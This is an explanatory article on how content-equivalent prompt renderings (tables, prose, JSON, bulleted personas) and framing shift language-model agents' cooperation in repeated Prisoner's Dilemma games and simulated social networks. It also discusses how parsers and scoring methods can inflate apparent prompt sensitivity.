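# How prompt layout and wording change what language-model agents do, and how to test for it

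## What an agent is shown, and what can vary without changing the facts

A language-model agent is a program that lets a large language model, a system trained to continue text, choose actions in an environment such as a game, a website, a simulated market or a computer's command line. The model usually interacts with that environment only through text. At each turn, a program writes a description of the situation, called the prompt, and the model's reply determines what the agent does next. Many different prompts can describe the same situation. A program can present the history of a game as a table, a paragraph or JSON (a notation programs use to exchange labelled data), and it can describe the same options in neutral or loaded words. A *rendering* is the particular text used to present given content to the model. Some papers call it an "encoding" or "serialization".

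Social scientists and AI researchers now run experiments on agents and report how they tend to behave, such as how often they cooperate. If the rendering alone changes what agents do, some of the reported behavior may be due to the rendering as much as to the model.

### How a turn works

When an agent plays a game of several rounds, a program stores the game's state (the round number, past moves and points) and a *template*, which is a fixed text with slots. The templates in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) mark each slot with braces, as in {game_state}, and a program replaces the slot with the data for the current case. The model receives the filled template and writes a reply. Another piece of code, the *parser*, searches the reply for an action that the rules allow. The program carries out that action, updates the state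 and fills the template again.

Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *State Design Matters*, write the prompt at step t as

x_t = [M; φ(o_t, h_{t−1}); A]

where M is a manual of the rules, o_t the current observation, h_{t−1} the history in full or in summary, and A the list of available actions. The function φ turns observation and history into text. In their set-up the model keeps nothing from one turn to the next, so anything about round 2 that should bear on round 8 has to stand in the prompt for round 8. M and A are text too, and somebody had to word them. The part of the prompt that tells an agent its role, its situation and its options is the *briefing*.

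The code around the model can also affect the results. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) treats an agent's behaviour as the joint product of the model and a "scaffold", the code that manages prompts, tools and memory. This code includes the parser, which interprets the model's replies. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), a parser that could not interpret a reply asked for a new one up to twice and then recorded the uncooperative move. The study notes that this rule can only lower the measured rate of cooperation. But if one rendering drew more garbled replies than another, the model would also appear less cooperative under that rendering, even if it had not chosen to cooperate less.

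### One state in three renderings

The game in that study is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard test case for agents. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) uses four letters for the payoffs. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sets T, R, P and S at 5, 3, 1 and 0, so the four outcomes pay 3/3, 0/5, 5/0 and 1/1.

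In a single round, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 point and cooperating earns 0. But if both players defect for this reason, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

When the game is repeated, players can reward or punish each other's earlier moves. Over ten rounds against Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move, constant defection earns 14 points, constant cooperation earns 30, and cooperating for nine rounds before defecting in the last earns 32. Against a rule that always defects, constant defection earns 10 and constant cooperation earns nothing, so the best play depends on the opponent. Game theorists use backwards induction to argue for defecting throughout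 when both players are rational and know which round is the last. Defection is safe in the last round, therefore also in the one before it, and so on back to the start. People tend not to play that way. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds in 1950, and John Nash, commenting on the result, doubted that humans could reason backwards through such a long game.

Now suppose that three rounds are over and the agent must choose its fourth move. A program could render the history as a table:

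```
Round | You       | Other     | Your points | Other's points
1     | cooperate | cooperate | 3           | 3
2     | cooperate | defect    | 0           | 5
3     | defect    | defect    | 1           | 1
```

or as prose:

```
In the first round you both cooperated and earned 3 points each.
In the second you cooperated again, but the other player defected,
so you earned 0 points and they earned 5. In the third you both
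defected and earned 1 point each.
```

or as JSON:

```
[{"round": 1, "you": "cooperate", "other": "cooperate",
  "your_points": 3, "other_points": 3},
 {"round": 2, "you": "cooperate", "other": "defect",
  "your_points": 0, "other_points": 5},
 {"round": 3, "you": "defect", "other": "defect",
  "your_points": 1, "other_points": 1}]
```

A reader can recover the same facts from all three, which makes them *content-equivalent renderings*. The table puts the other player's moves in one column, so they are easy to read in order as "cooperate, defect, defect". However, its labels appear only once, at the top, and a language model receives the table as a single string in which the cells of a column are not next to each other. JSON repeats the label beside every value, but a reader has to compare two fields to notice that only one player defected in round 2. The prose makes that event hard to miss.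 It also adds "again" and "but", which hint at grievance and have no counterpart in the table. None of the three states the totals (the agent is behind, 4 to 9), and they are awkward to work out from the prose.

That is how the texts look to a human. Models differ in how they interpret them, so each model has to be tested. Wong and colleagues tried several renderings of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A dictionary (labelled lists, much like the JSON above) shows an empty peg as an empty list. Some models used this to rule out illegal moves, but another kept choosing moves from empty pegs. A matrix fills the empty places with −1, which some models mistook for a disk.

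Where related facts appear in a prompt can also matter. *HyperWorld* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) wrote the same facts about text adventure games as separate sentences, as triples such as (chest, is, locked), or as one line per object containing all the facts about it. It then trained separate small models on each format to predict the effects of an action. On games larger than those in training, 1.5-billion-parameter models made exactly correct predictions 91.4% of the time with the grouped format, 82.6% with sentences and 80.5% with triples, averaged over three training runs. At 3 billion parameters, the grouped format's lead shrank to between one and three percentage points. Because each model had trained on its own format, these results are evidence about learning from a layout, and only indirect evidence about how an off-the-shelf agent handles a layout it is seeing for the first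 time.

### The action distribution

The agent may cooperate once and defect once when asked twice for its fourth move with the same prompt. The object to study is therefore the *action distribution*, the probability that the model picks each available action given one prompt and one set of sampling settings.

The variation comes from the way a model produces text. For every next token (a word or a piece of one) the model computes a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws from them. A setting called temperature, τ, controls how strongly the draw favours the top score:

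p_i = exp(z_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ)

If "cooperate" scores 1 point higher than "defect" and no other reply is likely, the model cooperates 73% of the time at τ = 1, about 97% at τ = 0.3, and practically always as τ approaches zero. If the model writes reasoning before it answers, the formula applies to each token of the reasoning, and the probability of an action is the total probability of all the replies that end in it.

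Experimenters often keep the temperature low. Ye and colleagues used 0.3 in most of their runs, and Wong and colleagues used 0.2 to reduce random variation without removing it. But when two actions have nearly equal scores, a low temperature magnifies the effect of the rendering. If "cooperate" scores 0.3 higher than "defect" with the table and 0.3 lower with the prose, switching from the table to the prose lowers cooperation from 57% to 43% at τ = 1, and from 82% to 18% at τ = 0.2. When one action scores far higher under both renderings, a low temperature hides a real shift in the scores.

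A tester can estimate an action distribution by repeating the call many times and counting the actions, or by reading the token probabilities directly where the software exposes them. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports both for a small cooperative game. Counting is noisy. If the true cooperation rate is 50%, thirty calls give a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so 12 cooperative replies in one batch and 18 in the next would not be unusual. Any statistical distance between two renderings has to be compared with the variation expected from sampling alone.

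A cooperation rate over a whole game is more complicated than a single action distribution because each round's prompt includes the earlier moves. A rendering that changes the first move therefore also changes the history in every later prompt.

### Four kinds of change

A *layout change* rearranges the text but keeps its words as far as possible. Ye and colleagues list the choice of delimiters as an example. The same conversation history can appear as plain text, in a code block or between XML tags.

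A *wording change* replaces words but is meant to keep the meaning. For example, *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* includes a German translation of its game, on the reasoning that the description should not affect behaviour if the problem's structure stays the same.

A *framing change* alters the story or social setting around the same options and payoffs. In one version of their game, Ye and colleagues replaced "defect" with a description of exploiting the other person for personal gain, but kept all the points the same.

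A *content change* adds, removes or alters facts, options or instructions. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025), a study of repeated routing games, some agents saw only their own past actions and others saw everyone's. Ideally, an agent does respond to additional information, so a difference in behavior under these conditions is weak evidence of sensitivity to presentation.

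Real prompts often fall between these. Turning the table above into prose was meant to change only the layout, yet it also added a "but". *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) named the two actions Blue and Yellow to reduce framing effects, but swapping the labels also removes the social meaning of the choice. The prompt in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) counts years in prison: none for a lone defector, 1 each for mutual cooperation, 3 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone cooperator. The gaps between these outcomes differ from those in the points version of the game, so comparing the two would mix a change of story with a change of stakes, even though the prompt looks like a simple reframing.

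Framing is probably the hardest kind of change to separate from content. Another version by Ye and colleagues describes cooperating as "safer" and defecting as "riskier", although with their payoffs defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Their taxonomy also counts showing only the last three turns, instead of the full history, as a change of representation. By the definitions here it is a change of content, because it removes facts. Adding the totals, 4 to 9, would not change the content, because a reader can work them out from the rounds.

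### Wrong answers and different choices

Many studies of rendering use tasks with a right answer. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 could reach high accuracy on mazes only when the prompt gave the maze as an adjacency list, which states for each cell which others it connects to. *PetriBench* (2026) found a milder effect. It gave four models the same problems about Petri nets, a mathematical notation for processes that change step by step, as an edge list, as JSON and as XML. Accuracy changed slightly between formats, and the harder problems stayed harder in all of them. Because both tasks have answer keys, a harmful rendering lowers the score, and the experimenter can examine the errors.

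The fourth move in the Prisoner's Dilemma has no correct answer. Suppose an agent cooperates 80% of the time with the table and 40% with the prose. Either rate would seem normal on its own. An experimenter who ran only the table would report a fairly cooperative model, one who ran only the prose would report a fairly suspicious one, and both would have plenty of fluent replies to quote in support. If the layout affected accuracy, the experimenter could see mistakes within a single rendering, but a change in choices can be detected only by running a second rendering and comparing.

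The implications for experiments on agents are disputed. On one view, a researcher who uses the same template in every condition may mistake an effect of that template for a disposition of the model. On this view, the result has been shown only for that template until it also appears under others.

Others hold that much of the reported sensitivity is an artefact of measurement. Rigid parsers, small samples and paraphrases that subtly change the meaning can make a model look erratic when its choices have barely changed.

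A third position is that the rendering is part of the agent, like its memory and tools. On this view, no neutral prompt would reveal how the model "really" behaves, and an experiment measures the combination of model and rendering used in it.

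## The case that a single template can produce the finding

The view that an experiment establishes its result only for the template it used starts from a point about repetition. Suppose a researcher runs an agent a thousand times and reports that it cooperates in 80% of rounds. The runs differ in their random draws, but they all share one template. The reported rate then has three parts:

reported rate = the model's average across reasonable templates + the shift from this template + sampling error

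Extra runs reduce only the sampling error. Every run includes the template's shift, so averaging doesn't remove it. A narrow error bar means the researcher measured this model precisely under this template, but it can't be used to predict how the model would behave under another.

Most experiments compare a treatment with a control. When both use the same template, subtracting one result from the other removes the template's effect only if that effect is the same in both conditions. So the case requires evidence that layouts can change behaviour as much as the factors researchers study, and that they affect some conditions more than others. The case is also stronger if nobody can predict the effect, because researchers could correct for a predictable one.

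### Formatting and accuracy

The early evidence came from tasks with right answers. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a grammar that generates prompt formats a user might plausibly choose. A prompt in this grammar consists of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the data. Other rules set the capitalisation of the descriptors, the characters that join fields, and the numbering of answer options. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors, so "Passage: … Answer: …" is equivalent to "PASSAGE … ANSWER …" but not to a version with "Text" in place of "Passage". Equivalent formats therefore differ almost only in layout. The team also kept the worked examples and their order the same across formats.

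FormatSpread is a search method for estimating a task's *spread*, which is the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst. Measuring the spread exactly for 320 formats and 2,500 test items would take 800,000 model calls. FormatSpread instead keeps a probability distribution over each format's accuracy and uses half of its calls to find the best format and half to find the worst. In each round of the search for the best format, it draws one value at random from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of items, and updates that format's distribution. Promising formats therefore get most of the tests, but a format with few tests can still get a high draw because its distribution is still wide. With 5% of the full number of calls, the estimate came within 2 points of the true spread.

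Across 53 tasks, each tested with only ten random formats, the median spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and several tasks had spreads above 70. On one task, accuracy rose from 4.3% to 82.6% when the colons after "passage" and "answer" were removed. With 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

Badly formed replies cannot explain all of this. When Sclar and colleagues could read a model's probabilities, they mostly counted the valid option with the highest probability as its answer, so a badly formed reply could not lower the score. When they instead required the reply to begin with the correct answer, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Some of that increase came from replies that matched none of the options.

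For research on agents, the unpredictability of these effects probably matters more than their size. The team changed one element of a format, then another, and checked whether accuracy rose both times or fell both times. It did so in about a third of cases, the rate expected if the three accuracies were in random order. Format rankings also transferred poorly between models. A format that beat another on LLaMA-2-7B also beat it on LLaMA-2-13B 57% of the time and on Falcon-7B 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

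Prompt format can change which of two models scores higher. When one of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least 2 points under another format. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 test items. Two careful researchers whose prompts used different separators could therefore have published significant results with opposite conclusions.

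### A template and its explanation

An agent's template can also mislead researchers about why the agent succeeds. In ReAct, a popular way of prompting agents, the worked examples alternate between actions and lines of reasoning marked "think". Its inventors credited this alternation for the improvement they saw. In *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) rewrote the template in about a dozen ways and tested the versions in AlfWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online store.

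In AlfWorld, GPT-3.5-Turbo completed 27.6% of tasks with the original template and 46.6% when all the reasoning was placed in one block at the start of each example. The newer of two GPT-4 versions completed 26.7% with the reasoning lines and 70.0% without them. Claude Opus did worse without them, dropping from 56.6% to 43.3%. When 36 names of objects and places in the examples were replaced with synonyms, GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 1.6%, while GPT-3.5-Instruct fell only from 50.7% to 47.6%. When both examples came from a different type of task, all five models fell below 7%.

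Most of these rewrites change content or wording, so they are weaker evidence about layout. In the synonym rewrite, for instance, the examples used different names for objects than the agent's task did. The rewrite closest to a layout change reversed the sentences within each reasoning line. Success rates changed by between −8 and +7 points, which is hard to distinguish from noise when some models attempted only 60 tasks and the standard error was about 6 points. The WebShop results add almost no evidence, because no model completed more than 8% of tasks under any template. But the AlfWorld results do show that an explanation based on one template and one model can fail when other researchers rewrite the template and change the model.

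Both studies used models that newer ones have long since replaced. Sclar and colleagues tested LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5, and Bhambri and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-4o, an early Claude Opus and Llama 3.1-8B. Their results cannot show whether more capable models are equally sensitive to prompt changes, or whether those changes affect choices without a right answer in the same way they affect accuracy.

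### One persona in three layouts

The strongest evidence on choices comes from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma experiments of Ye and colleagues. In May, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argued in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that claims from simulations should go no further than their robustness checks support, citing a gap of 76 percentage points in GPT-5.2's cooperation. In October, Ye and colleagues published a fuller analysis with paired comparisons, a correction for testing many contrasts at once, and a measure of how interaction between agents changes the effect.

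Each agent received a persona, a short description of the character it should play, which told it to maximise its long-term payoff, study the opponent for patterns it could exploit, adjust its strategy and stay competitive. One version of the persona was in prose, another was a bulleted list, and a third was a table with a label and a value in each row. The wording also differs slightly between the three, so layout is not the only difference. Two copies of the same model, both given the same version, then played ten rounds. The researchers ran 30 games per condition, matched across conditions by random seed, and tested four models: GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2.

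Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98.2% of moves with the prose persona and 23.0% with the bullets. Each figure covers 600 moves, from 30 ten-round games between two agents. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 points per round, and agents scored about 1.5 points less per round with the bullets than with prose. With the table, cooperation was 97.0%, almost the same as with prose.

The changes in cooperation for all four models, in percentage points, were:

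| Change of persona | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose to bullets | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Prose to table | −1.2 (not significant) | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| Bullets to table | +74.0 | +63.3 | −0.3 (not significant) | −6.3 (not significant) |

The bullets are the outlier for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, while the prose is the outlier for Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek V3.2's cooperation hardly changes across the three formats. The GPT-5.2 results are enough to refute a simple rule such as "structured text makes agents more calculating", because the table is the most structured format and gives nearly the same cooperation as the prose. Sclar and colleagues likewise found that the effects of format on accuracy don't transfer between models.

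The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's drop runs from 62.0 to 88.3 points, which is wide for 30 pairs of games. It implies that cooperation rates in the games with the bullets varied by roughly 35 points around their average. If each move had been independent, with a 23% chance of cooperation, the rates would have varied by about 9 points. More likely, some pairs kept cooperating while most fell into mutual defection early, in which case few games had a cooperation rate near the 23% average.

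Ye and colleagues also kept the prose persona and changed the framing of the game. When the instructions described defection as exploiting the other person, GPT-5.2's cooperation was 19.3 points higher than with standard game-theory language. A description in terms of risk made no significant difference for GPT-5.2 but lowered DeepSeek V3.2's cooperation by 6.7 points. For GPT-5.2, rearranging the persona had roughly four times the effect of the most influential framing.

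The framing results also allow an unplanned comparison of two templates. Cooperation can't exceed 100%, so a rise of 19.3 points means that the standard description produced at most 80.7%. But the same model, with the same prose persona and payoffs, cooperated 98.2% of the time in the persona experiment. The two baselines should have been similar, yet they differ by at least 17.5 points. Some of this may be chance, given how much games vary. Wording is another likely cause, because the October study's appendix gives two versions of the game prompt. One sets the goal of maximising total points, and the other asks for a "reasonable" action in view of the history and the repeated game.

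### How interaction amplifies or hides a difference

The October study repeated the persona experiment against four scripted opponents: Tit-for-Tat, a player that chooses at random, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. For each opponent o, let Δ_o be the model's cooperation rate with one persona format minus its rate with another. Ye and colleagues then define

S_fixed = (1/4) · Σ_o |Δ_o|

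S_LLM = |Δ_LLM|

A = S_LLM − S_fixed

S_fixed is the average size of the format's effect against the scripts. Taking absolute values first prevents a rise against one opponent from cancelling a fall against another. S_LLM is the size of the effect when two copies of the model play each other. If the gap A is positive, they call the effect *amplified*, and if it is negative, *attenuated*. The table shows S_fixed followed by S_LLM, where 1 would be a change of 100 percentage points:

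| Contrast | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose and bullets | 0.271 → 0.752 | 0.315 → 0.777 | 0.070 → 0.357 | 0.101 → 0.013 |
| Prose and table | 0.589 → 0.012 | 0.429 → 0.143 | 0.074 → 0.360 | 0.055 → 0.077 |

For GPT-5.2, the effect of switching from prose to bullets is nearly three times as large when two agents play each other as when one plays a scripted opponent (A = 0.481). The difference between prose and a table averages 59 percentage points against scripted opponents but almost disappears between two agents (A = −0.578). A researcher who compared prose with a table only in two-agent games would conclude that the format doesn't affect GPT-5.2, although the same comparison against scripted opponents would show a very large effect.

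A simple calculation can reproduce the amplification. Suppose an agent cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the game. One persona format also gives it a 5% chance of an unprovoked defection in each round. Against an opponent that always cooperates, this lowers the agent's cooperation by 5 points, because the opponent never retaliates. When two such agents meet, one unprovoked defection ends cooperation for both, and their average cooperation over ten rounds falls by about 35 points, to 65%.

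Agents with different strategies can also behave identically when each plays a copy of itself. Tit-for-Tat and unconditional cooperation both cooperate in every round of such a game, because neither defects first. Over ten rounds against a player that always defects, Tit-for-Tat cooperates once and the unconditional cooperator ten times. Two persona formats could produce agents that differ in this way, and a game between copies of the same agent would not reveal it.

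But GPT-5.2's agreement between prose and table needs another explanation. Against an opponent that always cooperates, a player earns 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so its average payoff is 5 − 2c, where c is its cooperation rate. In the May paper, Ye and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 more points per round against this opponent with the table than with prose, and 1.46 more than with bullets. A gap of 2.00 is possible only if GPT-5.2 always cooperated when given prose and never did when given the table. With bullets, it must have cooperated about 73% of the time.

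With the table, GPT-5.2 defected in scripted games even in the first round, before the opponent had done anything. Yet when two agents with tables met, they defected in only 18 of 600 moves, so they must have cooperated in most of their first rounds too. Interaction cannot explain a difference that exists before anyone has moved, but the prompts may. In the October paper, agents in scripted games are told that the opponent follows a fixed, unknown policy, while agents in two-agent games are told that the other player is another model with the same prompt framing. If the May runs used these prompts too, gap A, which Ye and colleagues attribute to interaction alone, mixes the effect of interacting with the effect of being told who the opponent is.

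That confound weakens their account of the mechanism, but the numbers behind it are probably the best evidence for the section's main claim. Imagine a researcher who asks whether GPT-5.2 treats a copy of itself differently from an opponent that always cooperates. Combining the two papers gives an answer for each persona format:

| Persona format | Cooperation with the constant cooperator | Cooperation with a copy | Difference |
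|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 100% | 98% | −2 points |
| Bullets | 73% | 23% | −50 points |
| Table | 0% | 97% | +97 points |

If the researcher wrote the personas in prose, they would report no real difference. With bullets, they would report that GPT-5.2 distrusts its own kind, and with a table, that it exploits others and spares its copies. Each experiment would have a proper control in the same persona format as the treatment, but subtracting the control result would not remove the effect of the format, because the format changes the two conditions by different amounts.

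### Could unreadable replies explain the drop?

One objection is that the bullets may have caused the 75-point drop simply by producing more unreadable replies. In these games, when the program could not find a valid action in a reply, it asked once more and recorded Defect if that also failed.

Ye and colleagues report no failure rates in the October study. According to the May paper, they recorded whether the reply was valid for every decision, so they could calculate the rates from their logs. Without those rates, we can still work out how high the failure rate would have to be to produce the finding.

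Suppose first that a recorded defection doesn't affect later moves, and that agents with bullets would otherwise have cooperated as often as those with prose. If the program turned a share f of moves into defections, then (1 − f) × 98.2% = 23.0%, so f is about 77%. The payoffs in the May paper make such a high share very unlikely. With the bullets, GPT-5.2 cooperated in about 73% of rounds against the constant cooperator, so at most about 27% of its moves there could have been failed replies.

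But the other agent also sees the false defection in the history it reads, and may retaliate. If both agents stop cooperating for good as soon as the other defects, a much lower failure rate is enough. Failures on about 22% of moves would then bring average cooperation over ten rounds down to 23%. Since the program records Defect only after two failed attempts, nearly half of all replies would have to be unreadable to reach that rate, assuming that a second attempt fails as often as a first.

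The published cooperation rates do not rule this out, but it would be surprising. The required reply was a short piece of JSON with an action and a reason, the instructions for it were the same in every condition, and the program also looked for a JSON object within any surrounding text. With the table persona, the same model cooperated on 97% of moves, so at most 3% of its replies can have been invalid. If invalid replies were the cause, four bullet points in the persona must have disrupted the output format when a table did not. A real change in GPT-5.2's choices is more plausible, and a count of the invalid replies would show which explanation is right.

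### The layout of the history

Some layout changes have smaller effects. Ye and colleagues also showed agents the record of past rounds either as a table or as sentences, using the prose persona in both cases. GPT-5.2 cooperated 6.2 percentage points less often with the sentences than with the table. The other three models showed no significant difference. They also showed none when the researchers added summary statistics, such as each player's total points, to either version.

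These null results show only that the layout of the history had at most a modest effect on GPT-5.2 with one persona. Gemini 2.5 Flash's largest shift, from the plain table to sentences with statistics, was 13.8 points. That is more than twice GPT-5.2's significant shift, but Gemini's games varied too much for 30 of them to distinguish it from chance. The study also never combined different history layouts with the bulleted persona. GPT-5.2's games contain many more defections under that persona, and an agent might respond differently to a defection described in a sentence than to one listed in a table.

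### From one agent to a network

In their other experiment, Ye and colleagues tested whether a change in rendering can alter the structure of a whole simulated society. They placed 100 agents on a fixed social network for 15 rounds. Each agent had a fixed stance on the regulation of AI and saw recent posts from its neighbours. In each round, the active agents could post, repost, reply or stay silent. Each agent's profile was written as a bulleted list in one condition and as prose in the other.

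The main measure, *stance assortativity*, describes how far agents keep to their own side:

r = (w − e) / (1 − e)

Here w is the share of reposts and replies that stay within a stance group, and e is the share expected if agents chose their targets without regard to stance. A value of 1 means all interaction stays within groups, and 0 means stance makes no difference.

With prose profiles instead of bulleted ones, GPT-5.2 agents directed 5.15 percentage points more of their interactions at other groups, and assortativity was 0.194 lower by the end of the run. For comparison, the May paper varied how strongly the starting network connected like-minded agents. GPT-5.2's assortativity rose by 0.145, from 0.142 with the least like-minded network to 0.287 with the most. A researcher studying how like-minded networks create echo chambers could therefore get a larger effect from rewriting the profiles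 than from changing the network.

The study also compares each decision in a bullet run with the same agent's decision in the same round of the paired prose run. GPT-5.2 chose the same type of action in 99.7% of pairs, but the same target in only 55.1%. The target figure is hard to interpret because the metric counts a pair as a disagreement whenever either decision has no target, so two agents that both write an original post lower the score. The rendering therefore seems to have little effect on the type of action, but it is unclear how much it changes whom agents act on.

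A more serious gap is that Ye and colleagues report no baseline reruns in which both runs of a pair used the same format. At their temperature of 0.3, even those runs would not match perfectly. One differently worded post in the first round changes what neighbouring agents read in the second, and the runs diverge from there. If target agreement between two bullet runs were 95%, then 55.1% would indicate a large effect of the format, but if it were 56%, the format would explain almost none of the mismatch. The difference between batches that use the identical prompt is the *noise floor*, and without it readers can learn little about the format's effect from either agreement figure.

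The changes in cross-group targeting and assortativity do not have this problem, because they compare averages over 30 pairs of runs, and the variation between pairs shows how much of each change chance could produce. The 95% confidence interval for the change in GPT-5.2's assortativity runs from −0.220 to −0.167, well away from zero.

Gemini 2.5 Flash also interacted more across groups with a prose prompt, but its assortativity fell by only 0.035. Claude Haiku 4.5's assortativity did not change significantly. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which replaced DeepSeek V3.2 in this experiment, moved in the opposite direction from GPT-5.2, directing 7.35 percentage points less of its interaction at other groups.

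Some of the other network results changed between the two papers. In the May paper, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five raised assortativity by 0.030, a significant increase, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In the October paper, the number of posts made almost no difference (0.001), and more frequent activity raised assortativity by 0.068. The October paper does not discuss the reversal. Until someone repeats the profile experiment on new networks, its 0.194 is safer to treat as evidence that a rendering can change a simulated network than as an estimate of the size of the change.

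## The case that much reported sensitivity is an artefact of measurement

In these experiments, a program reads the model's reply and records an answer or an action. If the program misreads more replies when the prompt is a table than when it is a paragraph, the recorded results will differ even if the model made the same choices. On this view, much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. Its defenders also have reason to expect that a paraphrase won't change a chat model's answers much, because developers train these models on instructions in many different styles.

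### How scoring can inflate the spread

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested this by scoring the same models in two ways. They used four open models with seven to nine billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral) and three proprietary ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of the six benchmarks were multiple-choice (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond). The other three asked for free-form answers to questions about stories (NarrativeQA), mathematics problems (MATH) and short factual questions (SimpleQA). Each benchmark had twelve templates that differed in instruction wording, option labels and reply format. For example, one multiple-choice template ended in "Response:", and another told the model to write "I have chosen option [choice]".

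Researchers often score multiple-choice questions by likelihood. They compute the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt, and count the most probable option as its answer. This works well when the prompt ends with "Response:". But a model told to answer in the form "I have chosen option B" should put most of its probability on "I", and how the option letters rank at that point may have little to do with the answer it would have written.

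Rigid matching causes a similar problem with free-text answers. The usual NarrativeQA score counts the words a reply shares with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" gets only half the score when the reference is "50 years". Some of the NarrativeQA templates imitated a crime novel or a game show, and a model could easily phrase the same answer differently for each template.

For the comparison, Hua and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the reference answer and the model's written reply, and had it judge whether the two answers matched. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The low of 25% is what guessing among four options would give, which suggests that the scorer was missing the answer altogether. (The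 paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge. Twelve values with a standard deviation of 0.5 can't lie more than about 2.5 points apart, so that figure is probably a misprint.)

The ranking of the models also became more stable. Hua and colleagues ranked them under each template and averaged the rank correlation over all pairs of templates, where 1 means the same order every time:

| Benchmark | Likelihood scoring, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
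|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The middle column is the fair comparison with the first, because adding three models that are probably stronger than the rest raises the correlation without making the order of the similar models any more stable. Among the four open models, the order on GPQA Diamond still changed a good deal between templates.

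Older models showed the same pattern. When the judge did the scoring, the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, and its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. This is relevant to the format effects that Sclar and colleagues found in the same model family, because they also relied mostly on likelihoods. But their prompts included worked examples that showed the model where to put the answer, so they were less likely to measure likelihoods at the wrong position.

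A scorer needs to recognise different ways of giving the same answer, but it doesn't have to be a language model. For MATH, Hua and colleagues also used a rule-based scorer that simplifies formulas and recognises equivalent expressions, and its rankings were as stable as the language-model judge's (0.96 for both).

Their check against human readers supports the judge, but it also shows a limit of the argument, because many individual answers can change while average accuracy stays level. Three students marked replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates, and their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's. On 73% of the questions, the reply was either right under every template or wrong under every template. On GPQA Diamond the figure was only 52%, so for nearly half of those questions, at least one rewording changed whether Gemma 2 answered correctly. Random sampling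 played no part in this, since the model always took its highest-scoring token.

### When a failed reply becomes an action

Agent studies have no answer key, but they do have parsers. Suppose an agent cooperates half the time with both a table and a paragraph. The program can read every reply to the paragraph, but it can't read 12% of the replies to the table and records those as Defect. If cooperative and uncooperative replies fail equally often, the recorded rates are:

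paragraph: 50%

table: (1 − 0.12) × 50% = 44%

The 6-point gap looks like an effect of layout on cooperation, though the agent's choices are the same. With a failure rate f and a true cooperation rate c, measured cooperation falls by f × c, so the error is larger for more cooperative agents. An agent that cooperates 98% of the time would be measured at 86%. The error is easy to check in a single decision because it can't exceed the failure rate. It can grow beyond that in a repeated game, where the other player may retaliate for a defection that never happened.

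Dropping the unreadable replies gives the correct 50% here only because they were equally common for both actions. If 9 of the 12 unreadable replies had meant to cooperate, the readable ones would give 41 cooperations out of 88, or 47%. It is safer to calculate the rate twice, counting every unreadable reply first as Defect and then as Cooperate. In the original example, this gives limits of 44% and 56%, and the correct 50% lies between them.

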